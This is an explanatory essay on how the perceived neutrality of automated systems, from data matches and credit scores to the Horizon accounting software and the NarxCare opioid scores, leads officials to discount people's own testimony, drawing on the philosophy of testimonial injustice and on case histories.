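# How AI's Reputation for Objectivity Affects Whose Account Is Believed

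## Testimony, credibility and what objectivity means

Government agencies, lenders, hospitals and courts often hold both a person's own account, given in a form, a letter or an interview, and a computer system's account of that person, such as a matched record, a warning or a score. When the two conflict, an official has to decide how much to believe each, and the system often has a reputation for neutrality that the person lacks. Research on that decision draws on the philosophy of testimony, experiments with decision-makers, and the history of agencies that automated part of their work.

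In an invented case, Dana receives unemployment benefit and declares no earnings for March. A computer compares her claim with payroll data, finds a payment of £900 from a café on 14 March, and raises a flag, an automated signal that a case may be fraudulent, mistaken or risky. Dana replies that she did the work in January, that the café paid her late, and that she has not worked since. She has no payslip and the café has closed. An official must decide what to believe.

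The official doesn't have to call either account false, because the payroll entry gives the date money was paid and Dana's letter is about the date she worked. Whether she owes anything depends on which date counts under the benefit rules. The payroll entry is also a person's testimony, since a bookkeeper at the café typed it in.

### Whose word counts

Dana is the affected person in this case, meaning the person an institution makes a decision about, such as a claimant, borrower, patient or defendant. Her letter is testimony, meaning what a person says or writes about facts they are in a position to know, offered to be believed. Philosophers disagree about what counts as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a strict definition from C. A. J. Coady, under which the statement must actually be evidence, the speaker must be competent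 to make it, and it must address an open question for people who need evidence. Elizabeth Fricker puts no limit on the subject or on how the speaker came to know it.

A more practical dispute is over what a hearer needs before believing anyone. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons cannot rest on more testimony. Their critics reply that nobody could then accept directions from a stranger in a foreign city. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is some reason to doubt it. Their critics reply that this would permit believing any anonymous blogger. An official who leans towards reductionism will want Dana to show that she is reliable before giving her letter any weight. A non-reductionist official may believe the letter unless there is reason to doubt it, and the payroll entry alone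 is not enough, because a late payment for January work would produce the same entry.

Epistemic authority is the standing to have one's word accepted on a question without having to prove it each time, as when a botanist with a doctorate identifies poison oak. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's word replaces the hearer's other reasons on the matter. Jennifer Lackey and others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, treat it as one very strong reason to add to the rest. An agency that closes a case because of a data match is letting the match replace all other evidence, so Dana's letter can make no difference. Authority is also limited to particular subjects. A payroll database may deserve to be treated as an authority on payment dates but not on when somebody was at work.

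A speaker suffers a credibility deficit when a hearer believes them less than their evidence and reliability warrant. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Miranda Fricker (2007) says hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) defines the deficit as *r* − *c*, where *r* is the speaker's reliability and *c* is the credibility the hearer assigns. Suppose eight in ten people who give Dana's explanation are right, but the official gives it a 50% chance of being true. The deficit is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If only one in ten were right, the official could doubt her without imposing a deficit. Agencies seldom know *r*, which makes the deficit hard to calculate in practice.

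Fricker accepts that credibility deficits can result from innocent mistakes, but reserves the term testimonial injustice for those caused by prejudice. In *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, Lackey (2018) argues that a speaker can be disbelieved even when the hearer rates them correctly. In her example, male scientists judge their women colleagues reliable, as the evidence warrants, but reject their reports because the men trust themselves more without good reason. Her argument concerns people who overrate themselves, but it can be extended to people who overrate databases. An official may think Dana perfectly honest and still side against her because the official overrates the payroll file.

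### From data matches to language models

The systems that produce these conflicts work in quite different ways. A risk score, which appears in two of the rows below, is a numerical estimate of how likely a person is to do something, computed from data about other people.

| Kind of system | How it produces a result | Examples | AI or simpler automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data match | Compares sets of records by a fixed rule and lists differences | Robodebt, an Australian scheme for raising welfare debts | Simpler automation |
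| Points-based score | Adds up weighted answers and records | Conventional credit scores; COMPAS, a risk assessment for US defendants | Borderline |
| Machine-learned score or match | Derives a formula from past examples, then applies it to new people | The Allegheny Family Screening Tool for child-welfare calls; face recognition in police searches | Usually AI |
| Language model | Generates text or code from a written request | Models that write the code for risk scores | AI |

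The last column applies the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act. Under the guidelines, whether a system counts as AI depends on whether it can infer how to produce its output. The definition includes fraud detection that learns from labelled transactions and expert systems that reason from encoded human knowledge, but excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

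Scores such as COMPAS fall between these poles because statisticians fit the weights to past outcomes and then leave them fixed. The guidelines exclude simple prediction systems and some uses of long-established methods, such as linear and logistic regression, but they include supervised learning in general. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), criticizes them as unclear. Whether a system is labeled AI determines which legal duties apply, but it matters less to whose account is believed, since Dana's payroll match can look more trustworthy than her letter without using AI.

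### Three meanings of "objective"

People who call AI systems objective may mean any of three things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* treats as separate ideals. The first is that the output correctly describes the world. The second is that the result does not depend on the discretion of whoever handled the case. In a strict form of this, which historians call mechanical objectivity, fixed rules or instruments leave no room for personal judgement. The third is that nobody's interests or values have shaped the answer.

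A system can remove discretion and still get the facts wrong. For example, a rule might estimate fortnightly income by dividing annual income by 26. A worker who earns £2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13 has an annual income of £26,000. Every clerk and computer applying the rule will get £1,000 a fortnight, which is wrong for all 26 fortnights. If the worker claimed benefit in the second half of the year and truthfully declared no earnings, the rule would create a discrepancy between the declaration and the estimate.

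Removing discretion from a decision can also leave values in it. The Nixon administration tied US social security payments to the consumer-price index so that they would rise automatically, without political bargaining. But Julian Reiss argues that the index itself assumes that whatever a consumer prefers is better for that consumer, which is a contestable ethical claim.

Child welfare agencies use risk assessment tools in pursuit of consistent and unbiased decisions. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena and Sage (2022) studied one that more than 30 US states adopted. They compared its scores with the notes of the caseworkers who had filled it in, and found that the scores did not match the risk to the family described in the notes. The mismatch does not establish which was right, but it shows that a standard form can give a different picture of a family from notes written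 by the same caseworkers.

### Where human choices enter a score

Before any software runs, someone has to turn a practical concern into a quantity that a computer can estimate. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls this step problem formulation and gives the example of a bank that predicts "creditworthiness" by predicting the probability of a missed loan payment. Creditors must also decide how many months of missed payments count as default, as *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) notes. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes the process as a negotiated translation and follows a company that wanted to send car dealers better sales leads. Its staff went through more than one definition of "better", including one that counted a lead as financeable only if the person's credit score was above 500. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018),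 the people a system covers and the actions open to officials are also choices, though technical work often takes them as given.

The thing that matters is rarely in the data, so systems use a recorded proxy for it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls it a proxy-construct mismatch when the proxy captures the real concern only imperfectly. The best-known example is a US health-care algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to represent their need for it. Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, trace the error to unequal access. Black patients used health services less than equally ill white patients, so their care cost less and they received lower risk scores. The cost predictions looked sound for both groups. A patient who claimed to be sicker than the score suggested could therefore have been right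 even when the system predicted costs accurately.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses when someone reports possible child maltreatment, also relies on a proxy. *AI Mismatches* (2025) explains that it predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, as a stand-in for long-term maltreatment. Foster care placement depends partly on the agency's own decisions. The tool condenses hundreds of administrative data elements into one number, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) warns that government files may hold more about poor families and communities of color, which would skew the tool's inputs. COMPAS has a section on the arrests and convictions of the defendant's relatives, according to *Compounding Injustice* (2020).

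Past decisions distort the records in a subtler way. Suppose call screeners want to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody investigates. Let *X* be what the agency knows about the family, *Y* the outcome on file, and *Y*(0) the outcome without an investigation. The screeners need E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without an investigation for a family like this one. A model that learns from all past cases estimates E[*Y* | *X*], which includes the outcomes of families whom investigators helped. Families who respond well to help then appear to be at low risk without it. One fix is to train the model only on cases that were not investigated. This requires that *X* capture the relevant differences between those families and the rest, and that there be enough such cases of every kind.

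In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic make this repair when asked to write the code for a risk score. With no hint in the request, the newer models handled the problem in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the prose mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it. Full instructions raised success to 99–100%, and the newer models nearly always succeeded with just a plain description of how decisions affect outcomes. The failures therefore come from leaving the choice to the model, which analysts may well do. In a study by Herdağdelen and colleagues, which Zhang and Coston cite, researchers randomly assigned preferences to expert analysts' AI agents. The analysts followed those preferences in 86% of choices about matters such as outcome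 measures and target populations.

A score also needs a threshold before it can trigger anything, and whoever sets the threshold must weigh investigating more families who have done nothing wrong against missing more children in danger. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued more generally in 1953 that because no hypothesis is ever certain, accepting one means judging how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report a probability and leave the acceptance to others. Isaac Levi replied that a profession's shared standards can settle the cut-off, so the individual scientist has no value judgement to make. Applied to risk scores, both replies leave the judgement to someone else, either at the agency or wherever the standard is set. Displaying the scores involves choices too. *Better Together* (2025) reproduces the screen that child-protection workers see in one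 US county. Three children on a single report score 16, 15 and 17, and the screen gives prominence to the 17.

Finally, someone decides what happens to people who score above the threshold. In Allegheny County, a high enough score leads to a mandatory investigation unless a supervisor overrides it through a separate process. The county's Hello Baby program also predicts long-term risk of maltreatment, but uses the prediction to offer services to new families. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) highlights research that treats the screening tool's design decisions as policy choices made outside democratic oversight. The agency also decides what to tell the family. Milano and Prunkl observe that people may not know a profile of them exists, may have no access to it, or may be unable to interpret it, and in each case they have little basis for responding.

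### Three views and where they part

On the injustice view, calling a system neutral wrongs the people it judges, because it leads others to believe the output more than is justified and those people's own accounts less. On the accuracy view, a system with a better record than the available testimony deserves the weight it gets, and officials who disregard it will make more mistakes, some of which will harm claimants. On the institutional view, agencies discount what people say through deadlines, workloads and the burden of proof (the duty to supply evidence or lose the case), whatever anyone believes about machines.

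They disagree on these questions:

- Does a reputation for neutrality change what officials believe? The injustice view needs it to. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, could produce the same deference with no belief in neutrality behind it.
- Accurate about what? A system may predict costs, payments or foster-care placements very well and have little bearing on the fact in dispute.
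- Can a credibility deficit be an injustice if nobody in the office is prejudiced?
- Who should have to produce evidence when a record and a person conflict, and what should happen if neither side can?
- Would Dana fare any better if the official distrusted computers but still had forty files to close by Friday?

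## How numbers came to be trusted over personal accounts

Officials preferred fixed calculations to personal accounts long before they had computers. In the best-known explanation, *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter traces this preference to the weakness of officials. An engineer whom everyone trusts can simply declare a canal worth building, but one whom outsiders suspect of favoritism needs a defense that doesn't rest on personal character. A published rule of calculation provides that defense, because critics can check the sum without trusting whoever did it. Porter concluded that such rules spread where experts are under attack, and that they can spread even when they are no more accurate than the judgement they replace.

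Experts who were not under attack could refuse to let numbers replace their judgment. In 1853 British actuaries told a parliamentary committee that no formula could show whether a life insurer was sound, and that only an experienced actuary could tell. They largely kept their discretion.

### The Army engineers and their critics

Porter's main American case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans harbors, waterways and flood defenses. Congress chose which projects to fund, and its members wanted projects in their own districts. Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* says that early in the twentieth century, outsiders usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so the Corps had little need for standard methods. It began to standardize its more routine economic procedures in the 1920s, according to the National Research Council's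 *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004). The Flood Control Act of 1936 then required that the benefits of federal flood works exceed their costs, but did not define a benefit.

Around 1940, electric utilities and railroads began to dispute the numbers, because utilities stood to lose customers to public dams and railroads stood to lose freight to barges. Other federal agencies disputed them too. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation works, both wanted to build the same dam. Local landowners would pay more under the Bureau's rules. The dam belonged to the Corps if its main purpose was flood control and to the Bureau if it was irrigation, so each agency had a reason to count the benefits in its own way.

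During the 1940s the agencies formed a joint committee to agree on methods. In 1950 it issued a manual, known as the Green Book, setting out which costs and benefits to count. Porter (2007) stresses in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* that engineers practiced cost-benefit analysis before economists took it up, and that the preference for standard rules came from the political constraints on the agencies.

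The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* makes a similar comparison with Europe, where elected politicians and rival agencies found it harder to challenge an engineer's personal judgement. But the American rules did not remove politics from the figures. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the Corps had to look impartial while accommodating the habits of Congress.

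The opponents who forced the Corps to explain its arithmetic were large companies and other government agencies, with staff who could redo the sums. A published rule is much less useful to Dana, the benefit claimant whose café has closed, than it was to a railroad, because she has no such staff and no access to the payroll file.

### Scientists who distrusted themselves

*The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) describes scientists who distrusted themselves, whereas Porter's officials adopted rules because other people distrusted them. Its evidence comes from atlases, the collections of pictures that anatomists, botanists and astronomers used as reference standards. Eighteenth-century atlas makers thought their job was to improve on individual specimens and draw the typical plant or skeleton. By the mid-nineteenth century, many scientists saw that kind of improvement as a temptation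 to resist. An *American Scientist* review of Daston and Galison's later book, *Objectivity*, links the change to new techniques of mechanical image-making, especially photography.

One of the book's examples is the physicist Arthur Worthington, who for years studied splashes by lighting a falling drop with a flash and drawing what he had seen. His published drawings were symmetrical, but when he managed to photograph splashes in 1894, they were lopsided. Worthington looked through his old sketches and found that he had seen irregular splashes all along but left them out as accidents.

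Mechanical objectivity would have prevented that mistake, but Daston and Galison argue that its appeal did not depend on accuracy. Scientists valued early photographs because nobody seemed to have interfered with them, even though many paintings resembled their subjects more closely, if only because painters used color. A payroll match may appeal to an official for the same reason, since Dana is the only person the official can see who has an interest in the result.

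Scientists later challenged this ideal. Galison's *Picturing Objectivity* (2006) describes how they returned to interpretation and trained intuition in the twentieth century, because an untouched image is often hard to use until an expert has interpreted it. Lenders and prison authorities were moving away from personal judgement at the time.

### From character reports to credit scores

American lenders once relied on written reports about a borrower's character. Josh Lauer's *Creditworthy* (2017) describes how Lewis Tappan, a New York silk merchant, opened an agency in 1841 that sold information about merchants in distant towns. Tappan's correspondents, many of them local lawyers, wrote about a merchant's property, business sense, drinking and marriage. Clerks copied the reports into ledgers and read them aloud to subscribers. The merchant had no say in what went into the ledger. Within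 two decades such agencies were selling books that summarized each report of local opinion as a coded numerical rating.

Department stores and local credit bureaus later kept similar files on ordinary shoppers. A store's credit manager would also interview the applicant, who could explain a late payment but might be refused credit because of an accent or a shabby coat. In Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*, Lauer traces modern scoring back to these bureaus, which began keeping files in the late nineteenth century.

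The statistical score came from Fair, Isaac & Company, a California firm that an engineer and a mathematician founded in 1956. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, notes that the firm's early scorecards were sheets of cardboard. To make one, analysts sorted a lender's old application forms by whether the customer had repaid. They then gave more points to the answers that were more common among customers who had repaid. A clerk could look up a new applicant's answers on the card, add up the points and compare the total with a cutoff.

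Suppose a card gives 30 points for five years in the same job and 10 points for less than a year. An applicant who recently changed jobs because a factory burned down gets 10 points, and so does one who was recently fired for theft. A clerk has no reason to ask why an applicant changed jobs, because the answer can't change the total.

Lenders in this early period wanted to process many applications cheaply and uniformly, and distrust played little part. Data & Society's *What Lenders See* summarizes Poon's view that operations researchers with military training invented scoring to automate a production process, and that predicting how individuals will behave is a different task. Poon's 2012 dissertation, also titled *What Lenders See*, shows that the firm later made repeated changes to how it built scores to satisfy social, commercial and political demands.

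The early cards used what applicants wrote about themselves. The general-purpose score that Fair, Isaac introduced in 1989 drew only on credit bureau files, so a lender could score people who had never filled in a form. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that buy most American mortgages from lenders, decided that every application needed such a score. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) traces the effect on mortgage finance. Lenders had used scores to turn away applicants below a cutoff, but investors began to use them to price loans to people with any score. These investors would never meet the borrower, and Porter expects numbers to be most persuasive in that situation. Whether a borrower's explanation reaches anyone today depends on how bureaus and lenders handle disputes.

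### When the number was the fairer judge

Many borrowers had good reason to prefer the scorecard to the credit manager. In the early 1970s, American lenders commonly ignored some or all of a wife's income because they assumed she would have children and stop working. Some asked couples about birth control, and many would not lend to a divorced woman without a man's signature. Loan officers discounted these applicants' truthful accounts of their earnings because the applicants were women, which is close to a textbook case of what Fricker calls testimonial injustice.

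Congress responded with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which outlawed discrimination by sex and marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and gave rejected applicants a right to know the reasons. Under the Federal Reserve's rules for the Act, a lender with an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" system could give points for age, as long as it did not count old age against an applicant. A loan officer working by judgement had far less freedom to consider age. A lender accused of prejudice could also show a regulator its scorecard, so in the 1970s credit did begin to fit Porter's account.

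It is harder to establish how much the scores helped. Fishelson-Holstine (2004) argued in *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations* that scoring widens access to mortgages, but did so as a vice president of Fair Isaac. Removing race and sex from the scorecard also doesn't undo any effects of past discrimination on people's jobs, addresses and repayment records. The law did stop lenders from openly discounting a woman's salary because of her sex. A reviewer who gives officials back their discretion so that they can hear people out has to consider how officials used that discretion before.

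### Burgess's parole table

Parole boards had even wider discretion than lenders. Illinois judges gave many prisoners a minimum and a maximum sentence, and a board chose the release date, often after a brief interview. In the 1920s the Illinois board faced accusations of selling releases. It asked for an outside study, and Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, contributed a method of prediction to the resulting 1928 report.

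Burgess took the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois institutions and sorted them by 21 factors, including type of offense, work record, marital status, age and the nationality of the man's father. Within each factor he calculated how often the men in each category had violated parole. A prisoner earned one point for each factor on which men in his category had violated less often than the average:

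*S* = the number of factors *j*, out of 21, for which *v*<sub>*j*</sub> < *v*

Here *v*<sub>*j*</sub> is the past violation rate of men in the prisoner's category on factor *j*, and *v* is the rate for all parolees from the institution. At Joliet prison *v* was about 28%. If men with steady work records had violated at 12% and men with irregular records at 44%, a prisoner with a steady record would get a point and one with an irregular record would not.

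Burgess then grouped the Joliet men by total score. Of those with 16 points or more, 1.5% had violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four points. He measured this gap on the same men whose records he had used to devise the points, which makes any method of prediction look more accurate than it is. Critics objected almost immediately that he weighted every factor equally, so that a category with a violation rate of 27% received the same point as one with a rate of 5%.

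The table also contained a good deal of opinion. One factor was "social type", with categories such as hobo, ne'er-do-well and gangster, and somebody had to decide which label a man deserved. Another was whether the trial judge and prosecutor had recommended leniency. Their statements could therefore earn a prisoner a point, but his own account of his crime or his plans could not. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026) groups Burgess's work with the period's eugenic theories of crime.

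Illinois put the method into use in the early 1930s. Laune, in *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability*, recalled being one of the sociologists the state hired to score men coming before the parole board. He soon wanted better factors, so he asked inmates for their hunches about which fellow prisoners would succeed on parole, then broke the hunches down into traits that a questionnaire could cover. The board would see only a number, though it was based on what prisoners knew about one another.

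Burgess continued to defend the approach, notably in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (1936). He had a strong case when the alternative was a board that might be corrupt or swayed by a prisoner's appearance. The Illinois board still interviewed prisoners and could depart from the score, as judges can with the risk scores that American courts now use.

### Horizon in the courts

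In the British Post Office's Horizon prosecutions, courts had to choose between a computer record and a person who denied it. Horizon was accounting software, not AI, and followed rules that programmers at the computer company ICL, later part of Fujitsu, had written. From about 2000 it recorded transactions in thousands of branches and calculated how much cash each should hold. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to repay only the shortfalls their contract made them responsible for, but in practice the Post Office demanded the money for almost any shortfall Horizon showed.

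In 2015, a computer fault meant that a Post Office branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, would have appeared to be missing £24,000 to anyone who did not know about the fault. The screen froze while the sub-postmaster was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the same £8,000 again. The accounts ended up including £24,000 that did not exist.

According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the preceding 11 years. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, as a private prosecutor. It was also the alleged victim, the investigator and the owner of the records, and it had a commercial reason to defend the system.

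Some sub-postmasters denied the losses in court. In 2005 the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who had called its helpline dozens of times about unexplained shortfalls, for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer for the trial. In January 2007 the judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, he had to show they were wrong. He lost and faced a bill of about £321,000 for the Post Office's costs.

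Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. She admitted false accounting, which meant signing off cash that was not there, but denied theft. Her lawyers asked for Horizon's underlying data and argued that the trial could not be fair without it, but the judge let the trial go ahead. The prosecution told the jury that Horizon had been working well in thousands of branches for years. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Three years later, a barrister advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's expert witness, who had testified against Misra, had known of bugs in Horizon and failed to disclose them.

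Many other denials never reached a jury. The Post Office often charged sub-postmasters with theft, then offered to drop the charge if they admitted false accounting and repaid the money. In some cases it also required them not to blame Horizon. These guilty pleas looked like confessions and made the next person's denial harder to believe.

Alan Bates and more than 500 other sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", and that its 2010 replacement was better but still had many faults. Bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times. Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Fraser also found that sub-postmasters could not properly investigate shortfalls with the reports Horizon gave them. They could truthfully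 say they had taken nothing, but only Fujitsu and the Post Office could trace the error.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in Horizon as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

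### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law had made it easier to treat Horizon's figures this way. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer and that it had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Baroness Chakrabarti recounting this history to the House of Lords in February 2026. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had pressed for repeal, complaining that prosecutions might fail on technicalities. The repeal took effect in 2000.

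Since then courts have applied the common-law presumption that computers work properly. A defendant who wants to dispute it must first produce some evidence of a fault, and only then must the prosecution prove that the computer was working. The Law Commission had relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by bad data entry, but Horizon's faults were often neither. James Christie, a software auditor, has argued in Computer Weekly that the Commission misrepresented the experts it cited.

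Misra might have been convicted even if section 69 had still been in force. In 1993 the House of Lords had held that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could vouch for their printouts, so Fujitsu's witness would probably have met the test for Horizon. The New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) reports the Ministry of Justice's view that deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence were to blame. The law could also be to blame, because when it requires prosecutors to prove less about a computer, defendants learn less about it if prosecutors withhold what they know.

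The ministry opened a call for evidence in January 2025. In the Lords, Chakrabarti first proposed reinstating section 69 and then, in March 2026, replacing the presumption with a narrower test. Under that test, courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it. Otherwise, they would have to be satisfied that it was reliable. Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments.

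Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, gave the government's reasons in the March debate (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). An estimated 90% of criminal prosecutions rely on some computer evidence, most of it uncontroversial, such as CCTV footage or hospital notes. Without the presumption, defense lawyers could demand proof in every case that the system worked. In rape cases that turn on social media messages, that proof might have to come from foreign companies that British police cannot compel to provide it. Levitt added that respondents to the call for evidence disagreed about whether there was a problem. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, had pointed out earlier in the debate that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules and that their courts still function. Levitt conceded that the comparison needed more work.

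Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could contest a computer error without access to the system that made it. Levitt answered that once a defendant raises a real issue, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was working. That does not help a defendant who needs the system's error logs to raise the issue. Levitt's proposed remedy comes closer to addressing this problem. The government would ask the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules of the criminal courts, to require extra disclosure and other safeguards where computer-generated evidence could decide an issue in the case.

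The Victims and Courts Act became law in May 2026 without Chakrabarti's change. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, with rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting such evidence. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 29 June, left the part on hearsay unchanged, and the presumption remained in place after the year's reforms.

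The Post Office, meanwhile, was back in court, opposing the first appeal over Capture, the floppy-disk accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. The appeal concerned a sub-postmistress who had already died. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an influential group told the Post Office there was a clear case that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

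## The view that claimed neutrality wrongs the people judged

Philosophers who hold the injustice view think the Post Office wronged its sub-postmasters in two ways. It took their money and prosecuted many of them, and it also treated their word about their own branches as worthless. The second wrong would remain even if nobody had lost money. On this view, officials can commit the same wrong with any system they trust because it seems neutral.

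### Wrongs to people as knowers

Testimonial injustice, which Fricker defines as a credibility deficit caused by prejudice, need not harm the speaker in any other way. Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, illustrate this with the television comedy *Everybody Hates Chris*, in which a teacher assumes that Chris, a Black pupil, comes from a poor, fatherless home. She gives him extra help and applies on his behalf for a scholarship meant for children of single parents who rent. When Chris tells her that he lives with both parents in a house they own, she doesn't believe him and replies, "Sure you do."

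Hermeneutical injustice happens earlier, when people cannot understand or describe what has happened to them. Society lacks the concepts they need because groups like theirs have had little say in shaping them. Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's sexual advances. When she claimed unemployment benefit, she had no name for this, so she gave "personal reasons" for leaving. The state refused her claim, and would have done so even if the official had believed everything on her form. As Milano and Prunkl recount, Wood understood her experience only after talking to Lin Farley, who had discussed unwanted advances with students in a seminar. Those discussions produced the term "sexual harassment".

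Fricker also distinguishes an informant from a source of information. A guest who tells the host it is raining is an informant. If the host instead notices the guest's wet coat, the guest is a source of information. Treating someone as a source is not wrong in itself, and a doctor does much the same when reading a patient's X-ray. Quaresmini and colleagues use the term epistemic objectification for treating a person merely as a source, with no perspective or reasons of their own. An agency would do this to Dana if it studied her payroll entry and past claims but had no way to consider her explanation that the café paid her late.

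### The argument about machines

Symons and Alvarado extend Fricker's account to machines by way of opacity, meaning that people cannot find out how a system reaches its results, either because the software is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, concentrates on how doctors use scores to judge whether patients are honest. Their arguments fit together roughly as follows:

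1. An affected person gives testimony about something they are in a position to know.
2. Officials also have the output of a system that the person can neither inspect nor correct.
3. Because officials regard the system as objective, they use its output to judge how far to believe the person.
4. The output does not deserve that much weight on the matter in dispute, so the person suffers a credibility deficit.
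5. A credibility deficit is an injustice if the person suffers it because of their subordinate position.
6. The person suffers this deficit because of their subordinate position.

Therefore, officials who rely on the system in this way do the person a testimonial injustice.

Opacity matters to the argument because it limits how the person being judged can reply. Symons and Alvarado point out that when a prejudiced witness testifies, a lawyer can challenge the testimony at trial or read the transcript aloud on appeal. Someone who disputes a secret formula cannot inspect it, so they have no equivalent text to quote. Parole boards usually cannot inspect the formula either, but Symons and Alvarado do not think this wrongs the board members, who choose to use the system and are not the people it judges.

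The third and fourth premises are claims about what officials do and how good the systems are. The philosopher Patrik Hummel has demanded evidence for such claims, and Pozzi's case is the most detailed attempt to provide some.

### An opioid score at the hospital

In July 2020, an American hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while her condition was still precarious. Someone there told her she might not realize how high some of the risk scores in her chart were. The scores came from NarxCare, commercial software that hospitals and pharmacies use to spot possible opioid misuse.

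US states keep databases in which pharmacies record the controlled drugs they dispense. NarxCare calculates scores from a patient's entries, using details such as doses, overlapping prescriptions, and how many doctors and pharmacies the patient has used. Pozzi writes that such systems can also draw on traumatic experiences and criminal history. NarxCare's maker does not disclose how it weights these attributes. Clinicians see separate scores from 000 to 999 for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, another for the risk of overdose, and a chart of the prescriptions.

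Kathryn knew that she had never misused opioids. According to Maia Szalavitz's report for WIRED, from which Pozzi takes the case, the likely explanation was her dogs' prescriptions. Vets had prescribed them opioids and sedatives, and the database listed these under her name, so she appeared to be collecting drugs from many prescribers. As with Dana's payroll entry, the conclusion could be wrong even if the records were accurate.

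Pozzi explains why a score can matter so much in a case like this. If a patient with a broken arm reports pain, an X-ray supports the report, and the doctor hardly needs to ask whether the patient is honest. Chronic pain often doesn't show up on any test, so the doctor has to look for what Fricker calls a marker of trustworthiness, a sign that a speaker is believable. Being a gentleman was one such marker in seventeenth-century England. Pozzi argues that doctors now treat a low NarxCare score as a marker of trustworthiness and a high score as a sign of the opposite. A report of severe pain from a high-scoring patient then sounds like a request for drugs. Denying opioid misuse doesn't help the patient much, since someone who was misusing opioids would probably deny it too.

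Pozzi accepts that a doctor with good grounds for distrusting a patient commits no injustice, but doubts that a score provides such grounds. The score rests on patterns among people who share some of the patient's attributes, and a doctor needs further evidence to conclude anything about this patient.

Interviews with clinicians give the account some support. In a study by Leichtling and colleagues, cited by Pozzi, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying prescription profiles unless the condition was acute and verifiable, so they made exceptions only when they did not need to take the patient's word. But a worrying profile can contain real evidence of misuse, and doctors have other reasons to refuse. Doctors who overprescribe can face legal action, and Pozzi notes that 13 states required health workers to consult the databases. A doctor who is afraid of the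 consequences might turn away a patient they believe. The interviews are therefore evidence that a patient's word can count for little, but they don't establish that the score's reputation for neutrality is the cause.

### Three ways to set testimony aside

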